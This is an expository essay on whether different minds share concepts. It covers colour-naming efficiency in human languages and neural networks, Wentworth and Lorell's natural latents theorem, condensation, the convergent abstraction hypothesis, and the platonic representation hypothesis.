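Learning from one another may also shape categories. Carlsson and colleagues describe an experiment by Jing Xu and colleagues in which people learned a randomly generated colour vocabulary, and each learner's answers were used to teach the next. Over several rounds the vocabularies came to resemble those in the World Color Survey, and a later analysis showed that they had also become more informative. But the participants may have drifted back towards the colour words they already had.

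Neural networks don't have these habits unless someone trains them to. Chaabouni and colleagues trained pairs of networks, a speaker and a listener, to play a guessing game. The speaker received a colour and sent a single word from a vocabulary of 1,024 meaningless symbols. The listener received the word and two colours, and had to pick the colour the speaker had received. Training rewarded success at the game and did not penalise a complicated vocabulary. In 60 successful runs, with harder and easier pairs of colours, the networks' vocabularies ended up about as close to the efficiency limit as human languages are, and within nearly the same narrow range of complexity.

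The games did not require such simple vocabularies. For the hardest game, Chaabouni and colleagues built a 5.39-bit vocabulary that gave perfect results, whereas the most successful pair of networks used 2.50 bits and succeeded 95% of the time. The vocabularies stayed simple because the words were discrete. When the researchers let the speaker send increasingly continuous signals during training, the vocabularies became more complex, and at the most continuous setting they were significantly less efficient. A larger speaker network made the vocabulary simpler, but only when the channel was discrete. *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* reports near-optimal colour categories from a different game, so the result does not depend on one set of rules.

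These networks did not always draw the boundaries where people do. Carlsson and colleagues came closer by combining communication with teaching. Each new pair of networks learned from 300 examples of the previous pair's colour naming, played a communication game, and then produced 300 examples for the next pair. Teaching alone tended to produce vocabularies that were too simple, and about 6% shrank to a single word. Communication alone made them too complex, but combining the two kept them within the human range. When the researchers started from efficient vocabularies that were unlike human ones, the average dissimilarity to the nearest human language fell from 0.38 to 0.25, and efficiency improved slightly. Most runs with three-word vocabularies also ended near real three-word languages rather than the theoretical optimum, so cultural transmission may explain these languages, which the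 bottleneck model gets wrong.

In *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025) separated two pressures, utility and informativeness. Utility is success at a particular task, while informativeness is how well the listener can reconstruct what the speaker had in mind, whatever the task. If a passenger has two words to help a driver stay on a straight road, the most useful pair is "straight" and "veering". A pair that splits the steering angles into equal halves, such as "left" and "right", conveys more about the angle and helps with other tasks, but it may be useless for this one. Tucker and colleagues trained networks to play a colour game, rewarding both utility and informativeness while gradually increasing a penalty for complexity, and compared them with networks trained for utility alone.

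| Colour vocabulary | Dissimilarity to human languages | Shortfall from the efficiency limit |
|---|---|---|
| Networks trained on all three pressures | 0.151 | 0.024 |
| Trained for success only, words as arbitrary symbols | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Trained for success only, words as points in a learned space | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Theoretical optimum | 0.18 | 0 |

The networks trained for success alone came fairly close to the limit but were much less like people. The networks with all three pressures were slightly more human-like than the theoretical optimum, but the difference was small compared with the variation between languages. In another experiment, which used photographs of everyday objects, limiting complexity also brought the networks' words closer to English speakers' names for the objects.

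### Colour words from language models

Language models have learned colour words from text that people wrote, so they should match human colour categories better than networks that start from scratch. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the survey's 330 colours as hexadecimal codes, the format used for web colours, and asked it to name each one from a list of 15 names. On an index of agreement where 1 means identical groupings, GPT-4 scored 0.59 against the answers of 103 English speakers, and the older GPT-3 scored 0.39. Two earlier laboratory studies of English speakers scored 0.73 and 0.75 against the same people. GPT-4 overused turquoise, which was its most common answer for 46 of the colours, compared with 15 for people.

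When asked in Russian, GPT-4 used separate words for dark and light blue (*siniy* and *goluboy*), as Russians do. The colour codes were the same in both languages, so the boundary must have come from the language of the question. This is good evidence that the model learned human categories but did not work them out from the colours.

In *Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias toward efficient compression*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) gave models random colour vocabularies with invented words and used each round of answers as examples for the next, much as in the experiments with human learners. The vocabularies became more efficient over the rounds, but only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the wide range of complexity found in human languages. *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, another version of the study, reports that the other models drifted towards very simple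 vocabularies. The invented words make it harder for a model to repeat English colour terms, so the result suggests a real bias in how it generalises. That bias may still come from training on human text, which contains much information about which colours people find similar.

Models that take images as input agree with people most on typical colours. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2025) tested six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On 111 highly typical colours, the models gave the expected name 83% to 100% of the time. On the full set of 330 colour chips, their agreement with two computational models of human colour naming was 64% to 83%. In a larger test, the models named 957 colours in words of their own choice. All the models used 21 terms in common, and these made up about two-thirds of the answers. Some models called nearly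 every blue "blue", while others distinguished light and dark shades. A model's language component affected its colour naming independently of its visual component, which is another sign that the categories come partly from text.

### Human perception is an input

Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that efficient colour naming does not depend on human biology, because networks develop it too. This is right about the pressure towards efficiency, but it does not follow that the location of the categories is also independent of human biology. The networks received colours as CIELAB coordinates, and the researchers used CIELAB distances to choose the pairs of colours and measure accuracy. Carlsson and colleagues and Tucker and colleagues also used CIELAB. Two reds are close together in that space because they look alike to people. Bees see ultraviolet light and respond only weakly to red, so a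 colour space based on bee vision would place different colours close together, and an efficient code for it would have different categories.

The need distribution (how often each meaning is needed) is a human input too, and it can change the answer. Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld modelled eleven meanings arranged in a row. When all eleven were needed equally often, more efficient vocabularies tended to be more convex, with a correlation of 0.93. When 91% of the need fell on the two end points, the correlation dropped to 0.29. In a variant where each meaning also had a duplicate elsewhere in the row, a similarly uneven need distribution reversed the correlation to −0.95.

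Defenders of the efficiency account can reply that human inputs do not guarantee the result. A language and its 39 rotations share the same CIELAB space and need distribution, yet the real language is nearly always more efficient. This is a good reply to the charge of circularity, but the need distribution comes from the languages' own naming data, so it could favour the places where people tend to draw boundaries. Holding out some languages doesn't remove that risk, since the remaining ones share many of the same habits. However, both human languages and networks were still near the efficiency limit when Chaabouni and colleagues treated all colours as equally needed. The results also held when they gave more weight to salient colours.

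*Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018), which defends the efficient-coding view, treats communicative need as half of the explanation. Need also accounts for some differences between cultures. For example, Imel and Zaslavsky cite evidence that languages of cold regions are less likely to use one word for both ice and snow. But if categories adapt to local needs, a mind with different needs should form different categories, even in the same physical world.

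Deriving colour words from the statistics of the world relies less on human perception. Tan and colleagues tried this with a large collection of photographs of 91 kinds of object. They compressed the average colour of each object while keeping information that helped to predict what the object was, so yellow would get a word if it helped to tell bananas from apples. The method was only partly successful, recovering some recognisable colour classes. The experiment still relied on people's choices of what to photograph, cameras built for human eyes, and a human list of objects. But it is a better test of the natural abstraction hypothesis than the survey, because the program was given no information about which colours look alike.

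### Whose categories are they?

The colour studies represent each language as an average over its speakers. If half of them call a chip blue and the other half call it green, the model represents them as one speaker who chooses between the words at random. The resulting soft boundary may not exist for any individual speaker.

Averages can hide large differences in how speakers of the same language name colours. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* studied the Hadza, a traditionally hunter-gatherer people of Tanzania. The average speaker could name only 11.7 of 23 coloured tiles, and "don't know" was the most common response. Named tiles received an average of 8.1 different terms each. Somali speakers named 88% of the tiles but disagreed with one another just as much.

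Disagreement on this scale fits poorly with the idea that a vocabulary is an efficient code, because the model's ideal listener knows exactly how the speaker uses each word. Zaslavsky and colleagues can reply that efficient vocabularies also name parts of colour space inconsistently. But that prediction is about a single code shared by speaker and listener, so it does not explain why two neighbours would have different codes.

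Still, the Hadza speakers did not group colours at random. When a speaker gave several tiles the same name, those tiles all fell within one colour category common in other languages 74% of the time. Each speaker had only some of these common categories, and which ones they had varied from speaker to speaker. People thus seem to draw on a similar stock of colour categories even when they share few colour words.

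## When two minds are guaranteed to share a concept

The forager and the packer used their one bit equally well but ended up with different categories. Many artificial colour vocabularies came close to the efficiency limit without resembling any human one. Pressure to compress will reliably produce shared concepts only if something rules out the alternatives, and John Wentworth thinks the structure of the world often does. His natural abstraction hypothesis combines three claims. The first is that the world abstracts well, meaning that a small summary of a thing usually contains everything about it that is relevant to things far away. The second is that many kinds of mind will find the same summaries. The third is that these summaries include the concepts people use every day.

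Each claim could be true without the next. The world might have good summaries, but so many that each mind learns a different selection. Or most minds might share a large set of concepts that does not include human concepts.

The hypothesis grew out of the question of how much a faraway observer can learn about a thing. If a row of people pass along a yes-or-no message and each person mishears it 10% of the time, the second person's version carries 0.53 bits about the original, but the eleventh person's carries only 0.008. Wentworth's telephone theorem, named after this children's game, covers any chain in which each stage depends only on the one before. Information about the start can never increase along the chain, so it must level off, possibly at zero. In the limit, whatever remains passes from each stage to the next without error. On this account, natural abstractions are the things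 that the world transmits almost perfectly.

In a detailed 2023 critique of Wentworth's work, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner pointed out that most useful concepts apply at moderate distances. The speed of a turning gear matters to someone a few feet away, but not in another galaxy. They also objected that the theorem doesn't show that the surviving information is small, which the hypothesis requires. Wentworth largely accepted both criticisms. His later work with David Lorell replaces the infinite chain with a finite number of parts of the world, and two parts are enough to illustrate the approach.

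### Same predictions, different latents

Two models can make the same predictions but work differently inside, a problem associated with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The problem also arises in factor analysis, which explains many measurements by a few hidden factors, because the measurements don't determine the factors uniquely. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) connects this problem to neural networks by treating the factor model as a basic kind of representation learner.

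In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every combination of observations, but Alice explains the observations with a latent variable $\Lambda^A$ and Bob with another, $\Lambda^B$. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses.

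Both agents' latents must satisfy a condition called mediation, which means that the latent accounts for everything the two parts have in common:

$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\; P[X_2 \mid \Lambda]$$

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium in a sealed container. If Alice doesn't know the temperature, she can learn about one chunk from the other, since fast molecules in one suggest fast molecules in the other. Temperature is a mediator because once she knows it, she can learn almost nothing more about one chunk from the details of the other, since chaotic motion has scrambled any other relationship between them.

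The other condition is redundancy. A latent is redundant if an observer could work it out from either part alone:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

Temperature also meets this condition, because each chunk contains so many molecules that measuring either chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature. A latent that meets both conditions is called a natural latent.

### The theorem

Wentworth and Lorell's main result is that any mediator determines every redundant variable. A redundant variable is one that can be worked out from either of two parts of the world alone. Once a mediator's value is fixed, the two parts are independent, but they must still give the same value for the redundant variable. Two independent quantities are certain to agree only if neither can vary, so the redundant variable has only one possible value.

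Bob's latent mediates by assumption. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's latent determines hers. If Bob's latent is natural as well, each determines the other, so the two agents have the same concept under different names.

No weaker condition on Alice's latent would give her this guarantee. She doesn't know which mediator Bob uses. He could use $X_1$ itself, which is a valid mediator because once $X_1$ is known, nothing in it is left to correlate with $X_2$. He could also use $X_2$, for the same reason. To guarantee translation in both cases, Alice needs a latent that she could compute from $X_1$ alone and also from $X_2$ alone, which is the redundancy condition. So naturality is both necessary and sufficient for guaranteed translation.

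Perfect redundancy is rare outside mathematics, but the theorem tolerates errors. If $\Lambda$ is roughly a mediator and $\Lambda'$ is roughly redundant, then

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_2)$$

The left side is the uncertainty that remains about the redundant variable once you know the mediator. The right side is the sum of the amounts by which the two conditions fail.

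Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with 2,000 coin flips. Carol has a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, with equal probability. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails won, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias is an exact mediator, since the two batches are independent once Carol knows it. The winner is nearly redundant, because both batches almost always have the same winner unless the coin is close to fair. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of doubt about who won the first. The inequality therefore guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most 0.058 bits of doubt about the winner. (A simpler bound, which counts the larger redundancy error twice, gives 0.12 bits.)

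The winner is not a natural latent, though, because it is a poor mediator. The two batches share nearly 4 bits of information about the bias, and the winner accounts for less than 1 of them. If Carol instead records which tenth of the scale her share of heads falls in, the unexplained dependence between the batches drops from about 3 bits to about 1, but the second batch now leaves about 0.4 bits of uncertainty about her record. Rounding a continuous quantity always involves this trade-off. It matters less for the temperature of a gas, because two large chunks of gas share so many bits about the temperature that an error of a bit or so is comparatively small.

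### The smallest mediator

The theorem also connects natural latents with compression. Since every mediator determines a natural latent, no mediator can have less entropy than a natural latent does. An exact natural latent contains precisely the information that the two parts share:

$$H(\Lambda) = I(X_1; X_2)$$

In the information bottleneck, let $X_1$ be the variable to compress and $X_2$ the relevance variable. An encoder that stores $\Lambda$ keeps everything in $X_1$ that helps to predict $X_2$, and each bit it stores gives a full bit about $X_2$, which is the most any code can achieve. For any $\beta$ above 1, the optimal code therefore stores the natural latent and nothing else about $X_1$. The threshold on $\beta$ is higher when the link to the relevance variable is less reliable, as it was between edibility and the eater's health.

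Where an exact natural latent exists, pressure to compress leads different learners to the same variable if they compress the same part of the world to predict the same other part. They also need enough capacity for the whole latent, because if a learner can hold only part of it, which part it keeps will depend on its needs.

### Two bits that agree 90% of the time

Two neighbours in the row of whisperers have messages $X_1$ and $X_2$, which are fair bits that agree 90% of the time. Alice uses the first bit as her latent and models it as a fair bit that the second copies with 90% accuracy. Bob uses the second bit as his latent and models the first as the copy, with the same accuracy. Their predictions are identical and exactly correct, and both latents are exact mediators. But if Alice tells Bob the value of her latent, he still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about his own, and vice versa.

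A third agent might prefer a hidden bit that both visible bits copy with about 94.7% accuracy. This also gives the right predictions, because two such copies agree 90% of the time. No further observation of the two bits could show which of the three agents is right.

Even a cleverer agent couldn't find an exact natural latent here. A redundant variable would have to satisfy $f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ every time. All four combinations of the bits sometimes occur, so $f_1(0)$, $f_1(1)$, $f_2(0)$ and $f_2(1)$ must all be equal. The variable is therefore a constant, which explains none of the 0.53 bits that the two messages share. Relaxing the conditions doesn't help much, because Alice's latent falls short of redundancy by 0.47 bits, nearly as much as the messages share.

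More data of the right kind can fix this. Suppose each part of the world contains eleven independent copies of the hidden bit instead of one. A majority vote among either group of eleven gets the hidden bit wrong less than once in 100,000 times, so the hidden bit is very nearly a natural latent. Any mediator that Alice or Bob chooses must almost completely determine the hidden bit. Temperature is natural for the same reason, since each chunk of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, and each molecule is weak evidence about the temperature.

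In general, an exact natural latent exists only if the two parts obey some constraint without exception and are independent once its value is known. Physical systems often come close. In some processes, a few features hardly change over a long period while many others become scrambled. The slowly changing features of the starting state are then an approximate natural latent between the start and the end. Some familiar concepts fit the definition badly. If three things are on the floor, no single one reveals that there are three, so "three" isn't redundant over the objects.

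### What the guarantee assumes

Alice and Bob have to make the same predictions, though only about the two parts in question. This is a mild assumption for two physicists measuring a gas, but a much stronger one for creatures with different senses or networks trained on different text. Wentworth and Lorell's error bounds allow for failures of mediation and redundancy, but still require the predictions to match exactly.

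The agents also have to divide the world into the same parts, which Chan, Lang and Jenner consider a serious weakness. Suppose two beads sit on a wire, 2 centimetres apart. The point midway between them is 5 centimetres to the left or right of a mark, and either bead may be the one further to the right. All four arrangements are equally likely:

| Arrangement | Bead A | Bead B | Midpoint | Bead further right |
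|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 5 | A |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | B |
| 3 | −4 | −6 | −5 | A |
| 4 | −6 | −4 | −5 | B |

If Alice takes the two beads as her parts, each bead's position determines the other's, so the parts share 2 bits and have a natural latent that contains both bits. If Bob takes the beads' midpoint and order as his parts, the parts are independent and share no information. The wire and the probabilities are the same in both cases, and physicists use both kinds of description.

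Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours one way of dividing things up, because influences travel locally. A quantity that mixes the states of several distant places makes little sense as a single part, and an evolving creature wouldn't normally sense it. Redescribing what happens within one place is harmless, since any reversible relabelling of $X_1$ alone leaves the theorem unchanged. One critic, who was only tentatively sceptical, answered that it seems very reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, even though this mixes places.

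Locality seems a good guide for beads and gases, but it helps less with a page of text, where the parts might be words, sentences or topics. The size of the parts matters too. A single coin flip gives little information about the coin's bias, so the bias is far from redundant over individual flips, but it is much closer to redundant over batches of 1,000. Wentworth and Lorell point out that grouping observations into a few large batches also gives much better error bounds. But the guarantee is no help for an agent that never groups observations this way.

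Even a guaranteed translation may be useless in practice. Bob could take as his latent the position and velocity of every molecule in one chunk of the gas. This is a mediator, and it determines the temperature, so the theorem applies. Yet Bob may never have calculated the temperature, and his model may have no variable that corresponds to it. Computing the translation could also be infeasible. Chan, Lang and Jenner note that information theory treats a message and a scrambled version of it as equivalent if the scrambling can be reversed in principle, even if that would take longer than anyone could wait. Wentworth agreed that the theory ought to cover how minds encode abstractions, and said that this had become his main project.

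*Natural Latents* suggests that limited bandwidth would make a learner represent a natural latent explicitly, because a system that must send its information through a narrow channel does best to send the smallest mediator. This follows mathematically if the channel runs between $X_1$ and $X_2$ and the learner uses it optimally. But a real network has many layers and predicts many things at once, so it might never need to compress one particular part of the world to predict another. Wentworth and Lorell present the suggestion as an intuition, not a theorem.

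Two learners can also share all the same information but divide it into different concepts. For example, one mind might track a hot gear's speed $\omega$ and temperature $T$, while another tracks $\omega T$ and $\omega / T$. Each pair determines the other, so the theorem counts them as the same latent, even though the second mind has no separate concept of temperature. Other parts of the world may determine which concepts are natural. A thermometer pressed against the gear responds to $T$ alone, so only $T$ is natural over the gear and the thermometer together. Whether the world usually contains enough interactions like this to single out one set of concepts is an empirical question. Chan, Lang and Jenner list it as a separate claim, that the abstractions minds use form a roughly discrete set instead of blending into one another.

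They also complained that the programme had produced few experiments, even though Wentworth regards the hypothesis as mainly empirical. Wentworth answered that he had run simple checks on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, and that he wanted the right theory before building impressive tests of it. The 2025 theorems deal well with the criticisms about infinite limits and missing proofs, but they assume that the minds divide the world in the same way and don't address how those minds encode their latents. Progress may depend on a handful of people, since Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work in the field.

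### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that every part of a system reveals, but most concepts apply to some things and not to others. In 2025, Sam Eisenstat proposed condensation, a theory that handles many overlapping concepts at once. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory with an information desk. The clerks answer questions from a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions together, and the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag. A good set of notebooks keeps the pile of fetched notebooks small for every combination of questions.

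Minimising the total amount of text would not achieve this. In an example from *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026), a fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and three words are then each drawn from that topic's two options (cat or dog, hammer or saw). The data contain 4 bits, one for the topic and one for each word. The table compares four ways of storing them by the number of bits someone has to read.

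| How the data are stored | To learn word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | All three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| One compressed block | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Each word separately, in full | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Word 1 in full; topic shared by words 2 and 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Topic shared by all three words | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The compressed block is as short as any exact record can be, but a reader has to decode all of it to learn anything. Only the last arrangement reaches the minimum for every question, by storing the topic separately as a concept that applies to all three words. In *Condensation and relevance*, Demski (2026) calls this property local relevance, meaning that a reader can answer a typical question from a small part of the record. The example supports a qualified version of the argument from compression, in which pressure to answer many different questions while decoding little of the record can produce separate,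 reusable concepts, but pressure to save space does not do so by itself.

Eisenstat calls a condensation perfect if it reaches the minimum for every combination of questions. He proved that for any set of questions, the notebooks tagged with at least those questions together contain the same information in any two perfect condensations of the same variables. A weaker version of the theorem covers condensations that are nearly perfect. The agreement between natural latents is a special case in which there is one shared notebook, as with the topic of the three words.

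The two bits that agree 90% of the time cause trouble here too. If the first bit goes into a notebook tagged with both questions, answering a question about the second bit requires reading 1.47 bits when 1 would be enough. If each bit has its own notebook, answering a question about both requires reading 2 bits when 1.47 would be enough. Demski notes more generally that perfect condensation isn't always possible, even approximately. The theory also ignores the computing needed to use a notebook, and its rule that the clerk must fetch every tagged notebook is hard to justify except by the results it leads to.

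In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat relaxes the requirements so that a concept need not be recoverable from each observation alone. For example, each observation might be the sum of rolls of two biased dice. One sum gives little information about either die, but we can infer the biases of all the dice from a large enough collection of sums. Under suitable conditions, including that no two concepts apply to almost the same observations, two good models of such data should still match concept for concept.

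Without that separation, agreement is weaker. Eisenstat considers a random walk, a quantity that goes up or down by one at each step. One agent could summarise it by recording its value near the middle, then near the middle of each half, and so on. Another agent could do the same with different cutting points. Each value in one summary is then nearly predictable from a few values in the other, but the values don't match one to one. Many natural scenes may be more like this than like a gas. A tree has branches and twigs with no clear gap between scales, so two minds could describe the same tree accurately and still have no exact counterparts for each other's concepts.

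Experiments on condensation have only begun. Kirchner scored features from small language models, using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the autoencoder's features got 86% of the way to the best possible score. They did worse on a task in which the model had to remember which of 50 words came first. The autoencoder split one concept into many yes-or-no features, and principal component analysis, an older method that finds the main directions of variation, scored better. On random stretches of web text, no method found concepts shared between positions. Kirchner attributes this to using word positions as the parts, so the problem of how to divide up the world remains. Kirchner did not test the agreement theorem itself, for instance by checking whether two separately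 trained autoencoders with good scores find the same concepts.

### Convergence without a guarantee

Eisenstat wants a theory of what agents have in common that doesn't assume one correct way to represent the world. But Demski observes that Eisenstat's mathematics does pick out one correct set of latents when its conditions hold. Kulveit doesn't require a uniquely correct set. In his convergent abstraction hypothesis, published in May 2026, he claims only that learners come to share concepts when their data, pressures and constraints are similar.

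His model is convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have very different ancestors but similar bodies, because they all needed to swim fast without wasting energy. But the shape also depends on having a spine. Squid hunt in the same water and look nothing like sharks. Similarly, a concept might arise repeatedly among learners that share some feature and never among learners that lack it.

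*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes several levels at which learners' environments can overlap. Everything in the universe encounters the same physics, so Kulveit expects aliens to have arithmetic, geometry and approximate objects. Aliens who lived at our scale, where a metre, a second and a kilogram are ordinary amounts, would probably also have categories like containers, tools and obstacles. Only aliens who had studied the Earth or learned from human data would likely have chairs, money and promises. Senses matter too, since an animal that navigates by sonar will learn some abstractions that a sighted one doesn't.

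Kulveit accepts that natural latents are one important source of convergence, where the world supplies stable, compact mediators. But he points out that convergence among similar learners is not evidence that their concepts are natural. If a hundred networks with similar designs, trained on similar photographs, all learn the same concept, we would expect that result whether the concept is natural or the networks agree only because they are similar. The same problem affects the evidence for the platonic representation hypothesis, the claim that improving networks approach one shared model of reality. *Abstractions are not Natural* goes further and disputes that we should expect a wide variety of systems to converge at all.

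One defender of natural abstractions replied to Kulveit that the pressures that matter are close to universal, since every mind needs to predict well and to use its time and memory efficiently. On this view, minds with different senses should still converge on many of the same abstractions. If so, the two hypotheses are hard to tell apart. The reply is strong where the world contains nearly exact natural latents that minds are able to store, because efficient prediction then favours one variable over all others. It is much weaker where minds have different needs, as with the forager and the packer. It is also much weaker for the two noisy bits, where two minds can make identical predictions and still have several latents to choose from.

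The hypotheses lead to different predictions about less similar learners. A natural abstraction should survive changes to a learner's architecture, senses and goals, as long as the learner still has to predict the parts of the world over which the abstraction is natural. A merely convergent one may disappear if any one of the three changes. Kulveit argues that the categories of ordinary image classifiers already depend on the learner in this way, because they hold up much better under adversarial pressure if the classifiers are trained on each picture at several resolutions. We would therefore learn less from a hundred more networks of the same design than from a few that each differ in one known respect.

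## Why training might push different networks together

Natural latents guarantee shared concepts only under strict conditions, but networks with different designs and training data often develop similar representations anyway. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) give the best-known explanation in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that neural networks "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality", even when their training objectives and kinds of data differ. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only shadows on a wall. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the events they depict or describe are the world outside.

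"Reality" here means the joint probability distribution over the events that generate the data, or roughly how often each thing happens and what tends to happen with it. "Shared" refers to the pattern of similarities between inputs, not to the vectors themselves.

### Three pressures

Huh and colleagues suggest that task variety, network size and simplicity bias all push networks toward similar representations. A network that only has to tell apples from toasters could rely on colour, shape or shininess. If it must also judge ripeness and estimate weight, fewer representations will work. Predicting the next word of arbitrary text involves an enormous number of tasks, so it should narrow the options a great deal. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, found that models were more similar when their tasks or training datasets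 overlapped, and that overlap in both had the strongest effect.

The argument from size assumes that some representation is best for the task. Two small networks may be too small to express it and may learn different substitutes, while two large networks can both learn it.

But a large network can also fit the same data in many needlessly complicated ways. If networks have a simplicity bias, and it strengthens as they grow, they should find the same simple solution among all those that fit. Favouring simple solutions is a form of compression. It corresponds to the $L(H)$ term of the minimum description length principle, which the training loss leaves out.

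Tasks and size mainly constrain a network's outputs, but the hypothesis is about its internal representations. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, point out that in networks whose layers only multiply by matrices, one can multiply a layer's output by any invertible matrix and have the next layer undo it. The network's outputs stay the same, but the similarities inside it change. Adding more tasks doesn't remove this freedom to change the representations, so something else must determine which solution training reaches.

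### From co-occurrence to similarity

Huh and colleagues show mathematically how one kind of training could lead different networks to learn the same similarities. They imagine the world as a sequence of separate events, each of which a camera or a writer can record. A contrastive learner receives pairs of recordings, some from nearby moments and others from moments drawn independently, and has to tell the two kinds of pair apart. It gives each recording $x$ a vector $f(x)$ and estimates the log odds that a pair is a nearby one as the inner product of the pair's vectors.

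Suppose apples, pears and toasters each make up 10% of recordings. Independent draws would produce an apple followed by a pear 1% of the time. If nearby draws produce that pair 4% of the time, and the learner sees equal numbers of nearby and independent pairs, the odds are 4 to 1 that an apple–pear pair is a nearby one. If an apple followed by a toaster makes up only 0.5% of nearby pairs, the odds for that pair are 1 to 2. The best possible learner therefore satisfies

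$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log_2 \frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c,$$

where $P(x_a,x_b)$ is the probability of the pair among nearby draws and $c$ is the same for all pairs. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of the two recordings. It is 2 bits for the apple and pear and −1 bit for the apple and toaster. Averaged over all nearby pairs, it gives the ordinary mutual information.

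The argument extends to other kinds of data if every event has exactly one picture and one description, and no two events share either. Two pictures then occur together exactly as often as the two events do, and so do the two descriptions. The pointwise mutual information is the same in all three cases, so a learner trained only on pictures and a learner trained only on text end up with the same similarities, apart from the constant. An exact match also requires vectors whose inner products equal these numbers, and Huh and colleagues prove that such vectors exist if the world is smooth enough.

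They tested the idea on colour. From the small photographs in CIFAR-10, they sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels at most four pixels apart and calculated the pointwise mutual information of their colours, treating each colour only as a label. They then arranged the colours in three dimensions so that pairs with high values were close together. For language, they put 20 colour words into simple sentences and arranged the words by the distances between the vectors that each of two language networks produced for them. After rotation and rescaling, all three arrangements looked roughly like CIELAB, a colour space in which distance reflects how different two colours look to people.

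The efficient-coding studies gave their networks CIELAB distances from the start, whereas here the human colour space was mainly a comparison. One of the language networks had also learned by predicting missing words, a training method the derivation doesn't cover. But the comparison was by eye and included few words, and the photographs came from cameras designed for human colour vision. The most likely reason for the success on photographs is that neighbouring pixels usually lie on the same surface, where the colour changes gradually.

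### When observations lose information

Real descriptions leave out details. Suppose that red apples and green apples each make up 5% of events, pies make up 10%, and only green apples tend to appear near pies. The pointwise mutual information with pies might be 0 bits for red apples and 2 bits for green ones. If every caption uses only the word "apple" for both, a text model has a single value for them, 1.3 bits. More training can't make it agree with the picture model, because the captions don't distinguish red apples from green ones.

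Huh and colleagues accept this limit. They doubt that language can convey the experience of a total solar eclipse, or that a picture can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that the information shared by two kinds of data limits how closely models of each can agree, and report that longer captions bring text and image models closer together. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, emphasise that one image fits many captions and one caption fits many images. They conclude that image and text models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. They compare this to overlapping *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the perceptual worlds of different animals.

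*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) points out three other weaknesses in the derivation. Co-occurrence statistics may differ between datasets. Vectors with a few thousand dimensions can't generally reproduce the co-occurrences of billions of items. It is also unclear why the argument should apply to language models, which are not contrastive learners.

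### When convergence can be proved

Ziyin and Chuang proved that two of the matrix-only networks described above will match perfectly at every layer, up to rotation and scale, even if they have different depths and are trained on differently scrambled versions of the same inputs. The match results from stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which updates a network from small random batches of data. The noise from this sampling acts like a small penalty on large gradients, which selects one set of internal similarities from among all the solutions with identical outputs.

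None of the three proposed pressures causes the perfect match. The competing solutions compute the same function, so in that sense they are equally simple. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights that Huh and colleagues list as a source of simplicity bias, breaks the match, and so does transforming the labels that one network has to predict. Bangachev and colleagues doubt that the result explains practical networks, because depth would be useless if every layer had the same representation.

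*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, October 2026) proves a theorem that covers more realistic training. It concerns joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which are networks that learn to give similar vectors to the two members of a pair, while a second term in the loss stops them from giving every input the same vector. If pictures and texts both record the world without loss, and the training pairs in each link the same states of the world equally often, then the picture network and the text network are solving the same problem. If that problem has a unique solution up to rotation, both networks find it, and the similarities between their vectors match because rotation doesn't change them. The more the picture pairs and text pairs differ in which states they link and how often, the more the two networks' similarities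 can differ.

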